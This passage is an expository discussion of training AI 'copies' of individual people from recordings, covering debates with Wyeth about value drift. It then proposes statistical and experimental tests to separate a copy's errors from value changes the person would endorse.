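The delay can't exceed the length of the recording, so training a model this way to run independently for a year would take more than a year of data. Recordings from present instruments may stop being useful at much shorter delays. In the fMRI model Spectator, the starting state had almost no effect on forecasts after three minutes, so older scans would hardly help and the model would have to rely on the situation and its parameters. Wyeth says the biggest obstacle is that the data must include everything outside the person that affects the action, or the model will have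 to predict the outside world as well.

He also warns against starting from a large pretrained model, which is how Binz and colleagues made Centaur, because a failed copy could then be much more capable than the person. When a commenter described imitating people by giving a language model a very long prompt about them, Wyeth replied that this was unlikely to generalize properly. He says that running a finished copy safely for a long time would require a good theory of how systems generalize while they continue to learn. He is trying to develop one but reports little progress so far.

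Another commenter suggested having an AI build a model of the whole world, including the person, and then extracting the model of the person. The extracted model could follow the person's current preferences, whereas a pure imitator is hard to keep synchronized with someone whose brain state keeps changing. Wyeth agreed but considered this technically harder. The approach would continually re-anchor the model to the person, which is possible only while the person is alive.

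A commenter and Wyeth disagreed about whether drift is bad. The commenter said his values had changed over ten years, so a copy running much faster would soon diverge. Wyeth answered that people usually endorse the way their values change. The commenter thought this was mostly a tautology, because people always judge by their current values, and partly justification after the fact. He thought only about a tenth of it reflected what the earlier self would have said if asked, and he could imagine becoming someone after centuries whom his present self would find horrifying. Wyeth replied that his own past self would approve of him, and that minds change most on the way to adulthood and are much steadier afterwards.

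The panel studies partly support Wyeth, since change slows with age, but it continues until about age 40 on average. The questionnaires also don't cover whether the earlier self would have approved, so the commenter's point about tautology remains unanswered until someone asks the earlier self. Others doubted that every person's values deserve copying, or feared that power would corrupt even well-chosen people. If power does change people, an accurate copy in a powerful position would change too.

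### Telling error from change the person would endorse

Let $v_0$ be the person's values when the copy starts, $\hat v_T$ the copy's values at time $T$, and $v_T$ the values the person would have had after living through the same experiences as the copy. Then

$$\hat v_T-v_0=\underbrace{(v_T-v_0)}_{\text{change in the person}}+\underbrace{(\hat v_T-v_T)}_{\text{error}}$$

Whether the person would endorse a change is a separate matter, and it can apply to either term, as these invented examples illustrate.

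| | The person would have changed this way | The person would not have |
|---|---|---|
| The earlier self would endorse it | Becoming more patient after having a child | Becoming more generous because of a badly estimated parameter |
| The earlier self would reject it | Becoming bitter after long isolation | Sliding into indifference as errors accumulate |

While the person is alive, researchers could measure the error directly. They would record what the person sees and hears for some months after the training data end, give the copy the same input, and then ask both to make the same choices. They would compare how often the copy matches the person's earlier answers with how often the person repeats them. If the person repeats 85 percent of those answers and the copy matches 80 percent, the gap is about twice its standard error with 500 choices, so a test of that size could just detect it.

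Researchers can also measure values more precisely in a copy than in a person. They can save the copy's state, ask a question, restore the state and ask again, so the copy never remembers having answered. Averaging many such answers removes most of the noise that keeps the questionnaire correlations near 0.55. With copies of many different people in ordinary simulated surroundings, the correlation to match after a year would be roughly 0.98. A lower correlation would suggest error, unless the simulated year was unusually eventful.

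Another test doesn't require comparison with the person. Two networks are trained on the same recording from different random starting parameters, and both are run through the same simulated year many times to average out chance. The person would have ended up with one set of typical values, so if the networks end up with different ones, at least one is wrong. If their errors are independent and each has variance $\sigma^2$, the average squared difference between them is $2\sigma^2$. Errors that both networks share, such as those from a slow variable that the short recording misrepresents in the same way for each, cancel out of the difference, so this test usually underestimates the networks' error.

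To measure endorsement, researchers could use a saved copy of the model from the start of the run as the earlier self. They would tell the copy how the model's values changed and which experiences led to the change, then ask whether it approves. This avoids the tautology, because the copy still has the old values. The test needs a control, since the copy might approve any change that comes with a persuasive enough story. The researchers would therefore mix the real changes with invented ones of the same size, each with an equally plausible story. If the copy approved both kinds equally often, its approval would be uninformative.

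The saved copy comes from the same training and may share the flaws it is supposed to detect, so while the person is alive, researchers also need to check it against the person's own answers to the same descriptions. Those answers change too, if slowly, so researchers would have to collect them at the start and keep them. They also should not always reset the model after a rejected change, because in a copy of a 25-year-old, that could block much of the change that real people go through before 40.
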